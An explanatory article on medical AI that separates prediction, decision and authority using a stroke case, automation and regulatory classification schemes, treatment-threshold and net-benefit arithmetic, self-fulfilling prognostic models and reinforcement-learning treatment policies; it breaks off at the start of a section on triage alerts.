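# Prediction, decision and authority in medical AI: where decision support ends and autonomous decision-making begins

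## What is the difference between predicting, deciding and having authority in medicine?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses statistical models to do part of the work of patient care. Developers usually fit these models to large collections of past records or images. Hospitals use the software to pick out suspected bleeds on brain scans, to estimate which patients on a ward will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and, more recently, to draft notes, messages and orders. Many of these products are called clinical decision support (CDS), which means software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care. Whether the professional makes the decision, as the name implies, depends on what the software contributes in a given case and on what we mean by prediction, decision and authority, which people don't clearly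 distinguish in everyday speech.

A *prediction* is an estimate of a present fact or a future event, such as an estimate that a scan shows a bleed or a 20 per cent probability of sepsis by tomorrow morning. It does not include a recommendation. A *decision* is the choice of a test, a treatment, a diagnosis to act on, or no action, and it requires weighing a prediction against benefits, harms and preferences. *Authority* is the recognised power to make a decision take effect and the duty to answer for it.

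In five minutes, a family doctor can examine a sore throat, diagnose tonsillitis and write a prescription. The doctor predicts, decides and exercises authority, and has little reason to tell the three apart. In stroke care, they are divided among several people and, in many hospitals, a machine.

### From the scan to the signed order

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 71-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a weak right arm and slurred speech that began ninety minutes ago. Before any AI is used, the emergency physician thinks a stroke is likely, which is a prediction, and chooses an urgent CT scan of the head and its arteries, which is a decision. The radiographer carries out the scan because the hospital recognises the physician's authority, which is the right to order it.

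The scan matters because the two kinds of stroke need opposite treatments. In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery, and dissolving it with a drug or pulling it out with a catheter can save brain tissue if done early. In a haemorrhagic stroke, a vessel has burst, and the same drug can make the bleeding fatal.

The images go to a program that estimates a 0.87 probability that a large artery is blocked. Because this exceeds a threshold of 0.60, the program moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and messages the stroke specialist's phone. The 0.87 is a prediction. The program has no information about what the woman would accept or what the drug might do to her in particular. Someone at the manufacturer or the hospital chose the 0.60 threshold months earlier for every patient who would be scanned, and so decided how many false alarms the specialist would tolerate in exchange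 for fewer missed clots.

Next the radiologist reads the scan and reports a clot in the left middle cerebral artery and no bleeding. In identifying the clot, the radiologist estimates a fact, as the program did. Signing the report also commits the hospital to a diagnosis that other people will act on without rereading the images. The reading therefore contains a prediction, a decision (to work from this diagnosis) and an exercise of authority. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers, six of them doctors, about the AI systems they use. "We make the final call," a radiologist said. In the doctors' workplaces, software suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, and the clinicians kept the decision and the responsibility for it.

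The stroke specialist now has to choose how to treat the woman. The clot-dissolving drug raises the risk of bleeding, and removing the clot by catheter has its own risks. Both treatments become less beneficial with time, and the woman may take a blood thinner that rules the drug out. She may also fear disability more than death, or the reverse. This is a decision in the full sense, and some of the authority over it belongs to the patient, who can refuse. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* that how patients, families and clinicians share that authority differs a good deal between cultures and clinical settings.

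The last step is the order, which states the drug, the dose by body weight, the route and the time. The specialist fills in the form and signs it. No nurse would have given the drug before the signature, even though the form already listed the same drug and dose. The signature leaves the medical content unchanged, but it gives the order authority and identifies the person who will answer if the woman bleeds.

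The person with authority over a decision is normally also accountable for it, but an organisation can separate the two. Lee and colleagues found this in banking, where an automated system approved or refused loans and staff had to explain the result to customers. They call the pattern "accountability-authority asymmetry". The finding rests on five bankers, which is weak evidence of how common the pattern is, and the doctors in the study did not report it. Still, the term describes a recurring worry in medical AI, that the clinician signs for a choice that, in substance, a machine made. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of doctors in the United States, treats authority and accountability as separate questions in a non-binding framework of October 2026 for AI agents with clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance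 Framework*, the AMA wants health care providers to define what the AI may do and under what oversight, and then to assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

### The kinds of output

Software can be used at any point on this path in the woman's care, and how much people still have to do depends largely on the form of its output.

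| Output | In the stroke case | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Detection mark | A circle around a suspected clot | A prediction about one place in the image |
| Risk score | "0.87" | A prediction as a number |
| Ranking | The scan moves from ninth to first in the reading queue | Predictions about many patients, turned into an order of work |
| Alert | A message to the specialist's phone | A prediction that has crossed a threshold someone chose in advance |
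| Recommendation | "Consider removing the clot by catheter" | A proposed decision |
| Draft order | A completed drug order that awaits a signature | A proposed decision in a form ready to take effect |
| Executed order | The order reaches the pharmacy and the nurse acts on it | A decision in force; if the software released it, the software held the power to do so |

Rankings and alerts are hard to classify as either predictions or decisions. They don't recommend treatment, and stroke-flagging products are marketed in the United States as triage software on that basis. But they change which patients wait and which clinicians are woken.

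A software setting can be the only difference between a draft and an executed order. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a handbook chapter for hospital leaders, describes a tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, that can query a patient's data on its own and fill in sets of orders in advance. It also describes inbox tools that draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them.

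Some researchers think the tools in the upper rows of the table influence decisions more than they appear to. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, call "decision support" a misnomer, because most such tools give the doctor a finished conclusion that competes with the doctor's own judgement and do little to help the doctor reason. Theirs is an opinion piece, argued mainly from sepsis in children, but it notes that developers mostly train predictive models to reproduce what clinicians did, because past decisions are a convenient target. The definition of childhood sepsis requires a suspected infection, and in practice "suspected" means that a physician ordered a microbiological test. A model trained on such records outputs a probability, as any predictive model might, but part of what it estimates is whether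 a doctor would have been worried enough to order the test. A model's output can therefore be a prediction even when the data behind it mix facts about patients with doctors' choices.

### Four stages of automation

The oldest of the classifications in common use comes from engineering psychology, the study of how people work with machines such as cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered it as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, on the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model divides any task into four stages:

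1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. selecting a decision
4. carrying the decision out

For the woman with the stroke, the scanner and the network that delivers her images belong to the first stage, acquiring. The program's 0.87 is a prediction, which belongs to the second stage, analysis. The decision is the choice of drug in the third stage, selection, and giving the drug is the fourth stage, carrying out.

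Within each stage a machine can do more or less of the work, and engineers grade how much it does on a ten-point scale associated with Sheridan. At level 1 a person does everything. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, which describes the scale for farm robots, defines level 4 as the machine proposing one option while the human can still choose another. The middle of the scale matters most for medicine. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* describes a level 5 machine as carrying out its preferred option if the user approves, and a level 6 machine as giving the user a limited time to veto it. If the specialist is busy with another patient and does not respond, a level 6 system proceeds, while a level 5 system does nothing. At level 10 the machine acts without informing anyone.

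The model is good at showing that a product can be highly automated in one stage and barely automated in the next. It was never meant to explain what entitles a machine to act, so someone who knows that a machine carries out a step at level 6 still does not know who authorized it to do so or who is accountable for the result.

### What regulators and payers classify

Medical regulators came at the problem from the side of risk. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, published a framework for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a piece of hardware. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts such software by how much its information matters to the healthcare decision:

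- Software *informs* clinical management if its output will not trigger any immediate or near-term action. It may list treatment options or gather a patient's data in one place.
- Software *drives* clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment. Aids to diagnosis, aids to treatment and triage all fall here.
- Software *treats or diagnoses* if people or connected devices will act on its output at once or soon.

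The framework uses the software's role and the patient's condition (critical, serious or non-serious) to assign the software to one of four categories of impact. For a patient in critical condition, software that treats or diagnoses is in category IV, software that drives care is in III, and software that informs care is in II. Each step down in seriousness lowers the category by one, to a minimum of I.

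Very similar programs can fall into different categories if their intended use, meaning the manufacturer's stated purpose for the device, differs. IMDRF puts software that maps the growth pattern of a skin lesion and identifies it as malignant or benign in category IV, and software that monitors a lesion's growth to supplement what the doctor already knows in category III. One of IMDRF's own examples is inconsistent. It assigns a score for the risk of stroke or heart disease to category II under the rule for software that informs care in critical conditions, but justifies this with reasoning that fits software that drives care in serious ones. Both rules lead to category II, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the result, but it suggests that IMDRF found its own definitions hard to apply.

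The 2014 scheme measures how closely action follows the output, but not whether a person has to approve that action. A supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), adds this as a separate feature with four degrees. The output of *autonomous* software affects the next clinical action with no user intervening. *Conditionally autonomous* software does so only in some cases, for example by filtering out normal findings and passing abnormal ones to a clinician. *Supervised* software needs no approval, but a user watches and can stop it. *Non-autonomous* software gives the user something to consider. The same document unexpectedly groups probabilities, diagnoses, recommended doses and prescriptions under one type of output, "clinical interpretation or intervention", which does not distinguish predicting from deciding. Neither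 IMDRF document is law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made its own two-axis proposal.

Payers also need a classification, because they want to know whose work they are paying for. The AMA maintains the code set that American doctors use to bill insurers, and an appendix to it sorts AI services into three classes. *Assistive* software detects clinically relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions. *Augmentative* software analyses or quantifies data in a clinically meaningful way. In both classes, a physician must still interpret the output and write the report. *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches clinically meaningful conclusions with no physician involved at the time. The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels by what a physician has to do afterwards. At level I, the software offers conclusions that a physician must act on before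 anything happens; at level II, it starts the next step and gives the physician a chance to override it; at level III, it starts the next step and the physician must take the initiative to contest it.

For billing purposes, software therefore counts as autonomous if it makes a diagnosis without a doctor. This includes software that only interprets images and leaves all treatment decisions to a doctor.

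### From A0 to A4

Software that fills in orders and starts sequences of tasks fits these older schemes poorly. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level gradient designed for such software. The stroke examples below are not from the paper.

| Level | Name | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays the scan, the score and the time since symptoms began |
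| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends removing the clot |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the drug order, which the specialist must authorise |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Orders the routine follow-up scan for every treated patient, under a rule the hospital has approved |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages blood pressure over the following days and revises the plan as readings come in |

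Two boundaries matter most. Liu and Liu call the one between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A2, the software prepares actions that a system could execute, but a person must give explicit and informed authorisation for that particular case before each action is released. The line is drawn here because a specialist can accept the prepared order with one click but has to type to choose any alternative. The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the software may act without anyone authorising the individual case at the time.

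The level depends on who has the power to execute and on whether a human authorises each case. Liu and Liu also want a description of how strongly the software influences the decision, but this does not determine the level. A recommendation that doctors follow 99 times in 100 would still be A1. A hospital can therefore check the level using facts such as permissions and signatures, but a low level does not prove that a human thought the case through.

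Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a product, and they don't treat moving up the gradient as a goal. For software with delegated powers, they propose two documents. A "scope of practice" records what the software may do and under which conditions, and a "safety case" ties that permission to evidence from the place where the software runs. The article is a viewpoint, and nobody has yet shown that two hospitals would give the same software the same level. Liu and Liu include this among the questions that independent researchers still need to test.

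### One product, several labels

The stroke program from the emergency department is a fair test of the schemes. It estimates the probability of a blocked artery, moves the scan up the queue and messages the specialist before anyone has read the images. It does not recommend treatment. Each scheme's definitions apply to it as follows.

| Scheme | Label for the stroke program |
|---|---|
| Four stages (2000) | Analysis almost fully automated; treatment choice at level 1; sending the message near level 10 |
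| IMDRF (2014) | Drives clinical management in a critical condition: category III |
| IMDRF (2025) | Non-autonomous for treatment; supervised or autonomous for the reading queue |
| AMA billing taxonomy | Assistive, or augmentative if it also measures the damaged tissue |
| Liu and Liu (2026) | A0 for treatment; arguably A3 for the message |

A seller could call this product assistive while a critic calls it autonomous, and both could cite a respectable definition. The label can change even if the code doesn't. IMDRF's 2014 document puts image analysis "for making treatment decisions in patients with acute stroke" in category IV, so a manufacturer would raise the product's category by rewriting its statement of intended use in those terms.

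Most of the disagreement comes from using one label for several tasks. Liu and Liu avoid this by classifying each pair of one task and one action within the workflow where it takes place. Safavi-Naini and colleagues do the same in different terms. In their framework, a developer must declare the authority for each claim about what a system can do, rather than for the system as a whole, choosing among *monitoring* (the AI observes and gives feedback), *augmentation* (its output is one input to human reasoning) and *automation* (it replaces the human at that step, and people check afterwards).

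Safavi-Naini and colleagues give the example of a patient with an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder who wears an electrocardiogram patch at home. Software records the signal continuously and extracts the clinically relevant features when an abnormal rhythm appears. Both tasks are automation. Sorting the abnormality into a category of urgency is augmentation, because the result feeds the clinician's reasoning. The software may send the clinician a summary automatically for routine alerts, but this task becomes augmentation when the classification has serious consequences. Meanwhile, the software asks the patient about symptoms and missed medication. It can also dispatch an ambulance, but only after the clinician confirms. Safavi-Naini and colleagues count at least seven distinct competencies in this one system. Whether the system is autonomous therefore depends on the task.

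The framework is a conceptual proposal that has not been tested in a trial, and its full grid of conditions, settings, roles and tasks has billions of cells, far more than any regulator could examine. The narrower point does not depend on the grid, and writers in other specialties have reached it independently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* notes that a highly capable system can hold little delegated authority if a clinician must approve each action. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting separately what the robot can execute, what the AI can recommend, how much of the workflow runs unattended and who remains accountable.

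Even for a single task, the same software could have authority over one patient's case and not another's. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes that an algorithm act alone on patients who meet defined criteria and only advise on the rest. Safavi-Naini and colleagues add that the layout of a screen, or the confidence with which it presents a result, can change how much authority the user in effect gives the system, whatever its formal label.

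## Why does an accurate prediction not settle what to do?

Classifying a product task by task shows which steps a machine has taken over, but not why estimating and choosing should be kept separate when a family doctor does both in one consultation. The main argument for separating them comes from decision analysis, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, applied it to medicine in the 1970s.

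### The treatment threshold

Suppose a doctor suspects a disease, has no further test to order and must either treat or not. The patient either has the disease or doesn't, so there are four possible results. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which gives each result a utility, a number for how good it is for the patient. For someone who has the disease, the benefit of treatment, B, is the utility with treatment minus the utility without it. For someone who doesn't, the harm of treatment, H, is the utility without treatment minus the utility with it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. The doctor should treat when the gain is larger:

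p × B > (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives:

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, and it does not depend on the prediction. A sharper scan or more training data can make p more accurate, but H and B depend on what the treatment does to people and how much those effects matter to them.

Two hypothetical patients each have a suspected blood clot in the lung, and a model accurately gives each a 20 per cent probability of having one. The first patient has a low risk of bleeding, so the harm of giving a blood thinner when there is no clot (H) is 1, and the benefit of giving it when there is one (B) is 9. The threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Treatment gains 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 on average and loses 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the doctor should treat. The second patient had a bleeding ulcer last month. The extra danger adds two units of harm whether or not there is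 a clot, which raises H to 3, lowers B to 7 and moves the threshold to 30 per cent. Treatment now gains 1.4 and loses 2.4, so the doctor should not treat, even though the predicted probability is the same.

The patients can also differ only in what they care about. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harm of treatment against the harm of the disease. Suppose an untreated disease causes a serious event in 20 per cent of those who have it, a drug halves this risk, and the drug causes serious bleeding in 2 per cent of those who take it. For a patient who considers the event and the bleeding equally bad, the threshold is 0.02/(0.5 × 0.2), or 20 per cent. For one who considers the bleeding twice as bad, it is 40 per cent. If each has a 30 per cent probability of disease, the first should take the drug and the second should not.

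The decision also depends on what the score is the probability of. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic formula counts the same risk twice when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second clot in someone who has already had one. They propose assuming that the patient has the disease and comparing the risk of the event with a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. With the numbers above, that is 0.02/0.5, or 4 per cent. A score of 10 per cent therefore justifies the drug if it is the chance of suffering the event, but not if it is the chance of having the disease.

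If a further test is available, the decision has two thresholds instead of one. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a lower "testing" threshold and an upper "test-treatment" threshold from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Below the lower threshold the doctor neither tests nor treats, between the two the doctor tests first, and above the upper one the doctor treats without testing. A 20 per cent score can fall in any of these ranges, depending on the test and the treatment.

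Doctors rarely do this arithmetic. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the calculated thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors use, partly because people don't maximise expected utility and partly because researchers have misapplied the model or left out patients' values. This is a fair objection to the formula as a description of practice, but treatment decisions still require weighing benefits against harms. Guidelines often do this without showing how. Many guidelines on recurrent clots, for example, class a five-year risk above 30 per cent as high and one of 3 per cent or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not establish how those figures were calculated.

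### What the accuracy figures leave out

Developers usually report a model's accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show where to set a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a group of 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10 per cent at which surgeons often recommend the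 more extensive operation. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

A threshold requires a *calibrated* model. If a model is calibrated, about 20 per cent of the patients given a 20 per cent probability of a condition turn out to have it. ADNEX fell short, since the women had 23 per cent more cancers than its probabilities implied. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gives every patient the average risk can be perfectly calibrated without helping a doctor identify who needs surgery.

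*Net benefit* is a measure that includes the consequences of errors. For n patients and a threshold t, it is the proportion of true positives minus a weighted proportion of false positives:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

The weight t/(1 − t) is the ratio of H to B that the threshold implies. At 10 per cent it is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments do as much harm as one necessary treatment does good. If a model flags 280 of 1,000 patients, 80 correctly and 200 wrongly, its net benefit at that threshold is 0.080 − 0.200 × 1/9, or about 0.058. This is equivalent to finding 58 sick patients in every 1,000 without treating any healthy ones.

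Now suppose these 280 people weigh benefit and harm as the patient with the ulcer did, with a threshold of 30 per cent. The weight rises to 3/7, and the net benefit falls to about −0.006. The hospital would do better to treat nobody, even though the model has flagged the same people and made the same mistakes. Hoessly (2026) explains in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that a model beats treating no one only if the proportion of flagged patients who have the condition exceeds the threshold. Here that proportion is 80 out of 280, or 29 per cent, which is above 10 per cent but just below 30. The model must also beat treating everyone, which it does only if the proportion of unflagged patients who have the condition is below the threshold.

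Poor calibration can cause either condition to fail. If a model overestimates risk, more healthy people are flagged, so a smaller share of the flagged group is sick. Underestimating risk leaves sick people untreated. A model can therefore rank patients well and still lead to worse decisions than a rule that ignores it.

At the 10 per cent threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 women who had cancer and 164 who did not, for a net benefit of 0.44. Nearly half of the women had cancer, so the same formula gives 0.43 for performing the extensive operation on all of them. Even with an AUROC of 0.91, ADNEX therefore gave a fairly small improvement at that threshold. The choice of threshold is also a matter of opinion. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries, the acceptable thresholds ranged from 5 per cent, which means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, to 40 per cent,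 which means accepting three for every two. Clinicians could therefore agree on a woman's probability of cancer and still disagree about whether to perform the extensive operation.

### Probabilities that depend on past care

A calibrated probability can still be the wrong one to compare with a threshold. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a large project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

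The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The low predicted risk was therefore correct under existing practice. But a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk if the patient goes home. A hospital that used the predicted risk instead would have withdrawn the treatment that kept it low.

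The researchers rejected the neural network even though they knew several ways to correct the asthma effect. They worried that it might contain similar patterns nobody could see, such as a low predicted risk for pregnant women who had also received aggressive care. They chose logistic regression, which had picked up the same effect, because a person could find the weight on asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to the project's records of 14,199 patients. Asthma again appeared to protect people, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can delete or redraw such a term, which is an advantage, but the redrawn value is still the expert's judgement because the records contain little about asthmatics who did not get intensive care.

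The problem gets harder once a hospital starts acting on a model's predictions, because they then affect the outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how acting on a prediction can make it turn out wrong or right. For example, a patient with a high predicted risk of readmission may get preventive care that keeps them out of hospital. But if a model predicts a high risk of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

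van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the usual checks can miss the harm. In their example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients whom the model expects to live longest. These are the ones with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

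As a hypothetical example, suppose the two groups are equal in size and that, with radiotherapy, 60 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 per cent of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. The model's AUROC is 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group drops to 25 per cent. The AUROC rises to 0.68 because the groups' survival rates are now further apart. Anyone who monitored only the AUROC would report that the model had improved.

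Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. They prove that if a treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for the group with the better prognosis, the model's AUROC cannot fall after the model comes into use, however accurate it was at first. Real hospitals are more complicated, and the proof does not cover past treatment that varied from patient to patient.

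Checking calibration gives more warning, because in the example the model still predicts that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 25 per cent now do. However, a model that improved treatment would also lose its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has caused no change in treatment that affected outcomes. In the paper's 2023 preprint, they recommend measuring what happens to patients, ideally in a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers get the model.

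Without such a trial, the harm may never show up in a hospital's data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a form of artificial lung support, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is under 10 per cent. If the model puts recipients of stem-cell transplants in that group, the hospital will not find out when better ECMO machines could save them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) argues that such predictions obstruct learning even when the patient would have died anyway, because acting on the prediction still changes how the death comes about. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes a partial remedy of giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. This leaves the developer with less data and requires someone to know which outcomes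 were influenced.

Medical records also contain clinicians' own suspicions. Sokol and colleagues pointed out that in childhood sepsis, a doctor's order for a test can be part of the outcome a model learns to predict. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the model's inputs. A doctor who thinks a patient looks unwell orders a lactate test, and a model with access to the order can predict deterioration quite well. Yang and colleagues distinguish this from data leakage, the familiar error of letting a model use information from after the moment of prediction. Here the order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, but only because a clinician was already worried.

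Clinicians' own actions can contribute much of a model's measured accuracy. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models using only administrative data and staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published performance of models using the full record. They also cite an evaluation of an early sepsis model from Epic, whose AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the evaluators left out predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning. An updated version lost only about 0.02 in a similar comparison. Neither drop measures the clinicians' contribution alone, because the earlier cut-off also changes which patients and predictions count.

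A score built on the doctor's suspicion may help sort patients the team is already investigating, but it gives the doctor little independent reason to act and may fail on patients nobody has noticed. Yang and colleagues want developers to specify the stage of care at which a model is meant to work and to test it on predictions made before the first visible sign of suspicion, such as a relevant test order. Their article is a viewpoint, and such signs only approximate when a clinician became concerned.

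### The value judgement inside an alert

In the argument so far, the software makes the estimate and people weigh the harms and benefits. An alert doesn't fit this division because it needs a threshold, and every threshold implies some ratio of harm to benefit, even if the person who set it didn't have one in mind.

In the stroke case, the program messaged the specialist when its score passed 0.60. If 0.60 is read as a treatment threshold, it implies that a needless message does one and a half times as much harm as a justified message does good. That might be defensible if the radiologist would have found the clot two minutes later anyway. But someone may just as easily have chosen 0.60 because it produced a manageable number of messages, and the score may never have been calibrated, in which case the ratio means very little.

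Setting the threshold by a statistical rule doesn't avoid the problem. One common rule maximises the sum of sensitivity (the proportion of sick patients whom the model flags) and specificity (the proportion of healthy patients whom it doesn't). Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine. Another approach is to assign a harm to each kind of error and then search the data for the threshold with the lowest total harm. For ADNEX, with a missed cancer counted as nine times as harmful as a needless operation, the search gives 6 per cent instead of the 10 per cent that follows from decision theory, because the lower threshold partly compensates for the model's underestimates of risk. A surgeon who saw only the 6 per cent might reasonably, but wrongly, infer that someone had judged a missed cancer to be about sixteen times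 as harmful as a needless operation.

Because software isn't free of values, the case for separation has to be more modest. The hospital should know what the threshold is and why, and a doctor should be able to depart from it for a patient whose H and B are unusual. Showing only the probability makes this easier than an alert does, although an alert may be the only way to reach a specialist who isn't looking at the screen.

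### Learning the treatment directly

If the software will contain a value judgement anyway, a developer could make that judgement explicit and let the software choose the treatment. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* (2024) contrasts models that predict outcomes with models that learn a *policy*, a rule that selects a treatment directly from a patient's features. The usual technique is reinforcement learning. The developer defines a numerical reward, such as a positive score for survival, and an algorithm searches for the policy that yields the highest total reward over the course of treatment. In medicine, the algorithm generally learns from past patients' records. Researchers have applied such methods to HIV and epilepsy drugs, ventilators and antibiotic doses.

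There is a good case for policy learning, because choosing between treatments means comparing what would happen under each, and a policy learner is at least designed to do that. The pneumonia models estimated only what happened under the care patients already received. The threshold formula also covers only a single choice, whereas treating sepsis involves a long series of them, in which the fluid a patient gets now affects which drugs will help in a few hours. Sokol and colleagues give the example of two patients, one recovering and one declining, whose data are identical at one moment. A model that uses only those data gives both the same score, though one is ready for discharge and the other will soon need critical care. A method designed for sequences can take into account whether each patient is recovering or declining.

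Human decision-making has weaknesses too. If surgeons' thresholds range from 5 to 40 per cent, which operation a woman has depends partly on which surgeon she sees, and may have little to do with her own preferences. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) note that experts still disagree about the best treatment for sepsis after decades of research, and they combine reinforcement learning with models of the body's physiology to look for personalised treatments. Other people can at least read and criticise a written reward function, which they can't do with a surgeon's intuition.

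Results from patient records are encouraging so far. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (2023) reports that a learned policy for giving steroids in sepsis was associated with lower mortality than the clinicians' policy, based on records from an Amsterdam hospital set aside for testing. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022) divides patients with low blood pressure into 19 groups. Clinicians most often used vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, in 10 of these groups, while the learned policies did so in only 7 or 8. Changing the reward function altered the recommendations only slightly, which suggests that the exact choice of reward may matter less than critics fear, at least among the rewards tested.

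No patient in the steroid study was treated under the policy. The policy's lower mortality is estimated from patients whom doctors treated for their own reasons, and the records may not include all of those reasons. If doctors gave steroids more readily to people who looked worse in some way that nobody wrote down, the algorithm could misjudge the drug, much as the pneumonia models misjudged asthma. The steroid researchers call their work exploratory and want the model validated elsewhere before anyone tries it at the bedside. The researchers who studied low blood pressure do not claim that their policies are correct, and when they inspected the policies, they found recommendations that made no clinical sense.

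The second difficulty is whose values the reward reflects. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023) notes that earlier sepsis systems all used a reward their developers had fixed in advance, and tries instead to infer the reward from clinicians' behaviour. This replaces the developers' values with those implicit in past practice, which may include past mistakes. The patient has no say in either case. A reward for survival treats a stroke patient who fears disability more than death the same as one who fears death more. A developer could make the patient's preferences an input, but someone would then have to ask the patient before the software chose, which would restore much of the separation.

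Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict what would happen under each treatment option and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. The doctor might see a 12 per cent risk of death with a drug and 15 per cent without it, along with a 4 per cent risk of serious bleeding from the drug, and discuss with the patient whether the lower risk of death is worth the risk of bleeding. Such a model is no easier to build than a learned policy, which selects the treatment itself, because both depend on knowing what treatments cause, and the most reliable source of that knowledge is randomised trials. If the causal estimates are wrong, both will mislead. But if the developer has misjudged what matters to this patient, the doctor and patient can correct for that when the software gives them estimates, whereas they may not even notice the misjudgement when it gives them only a treatment.

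How much this matters depends on the decision. Some decisions, such as small changes to a drip, recur every few minutes and involve a trade-off that almost everyone would accept. If trials have shown that the policy for making them works, consulting a person each time adds little but delay. But when the decision is about major surgery or withdrawing life support, patients who agree on every probability still choose differently.

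## Do systems that only rank patients or raise alerts stay out of the decision?

A developer can build software that chooses no treatments and only affects which patient a clinician looks at first, or how many clinicians look at each patient. The seller can then say that people still make every clinical decision. Whether that is true depends mostly on what happens to the patients the software does not pick out, which differs between a stroke alert, a sepsis alert and a breast screening programme.

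### A message to the stroke specialist

In February 2018 the FDA allowed Viz.ai to sell ContaCT, which searches brain scans for blocked large arteries. It was the first triage product of its kind, and it resembles the program in the stroke case. The FDA announced it as "a type of clinical decision support software" and authorised it through the De Novo route, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market.

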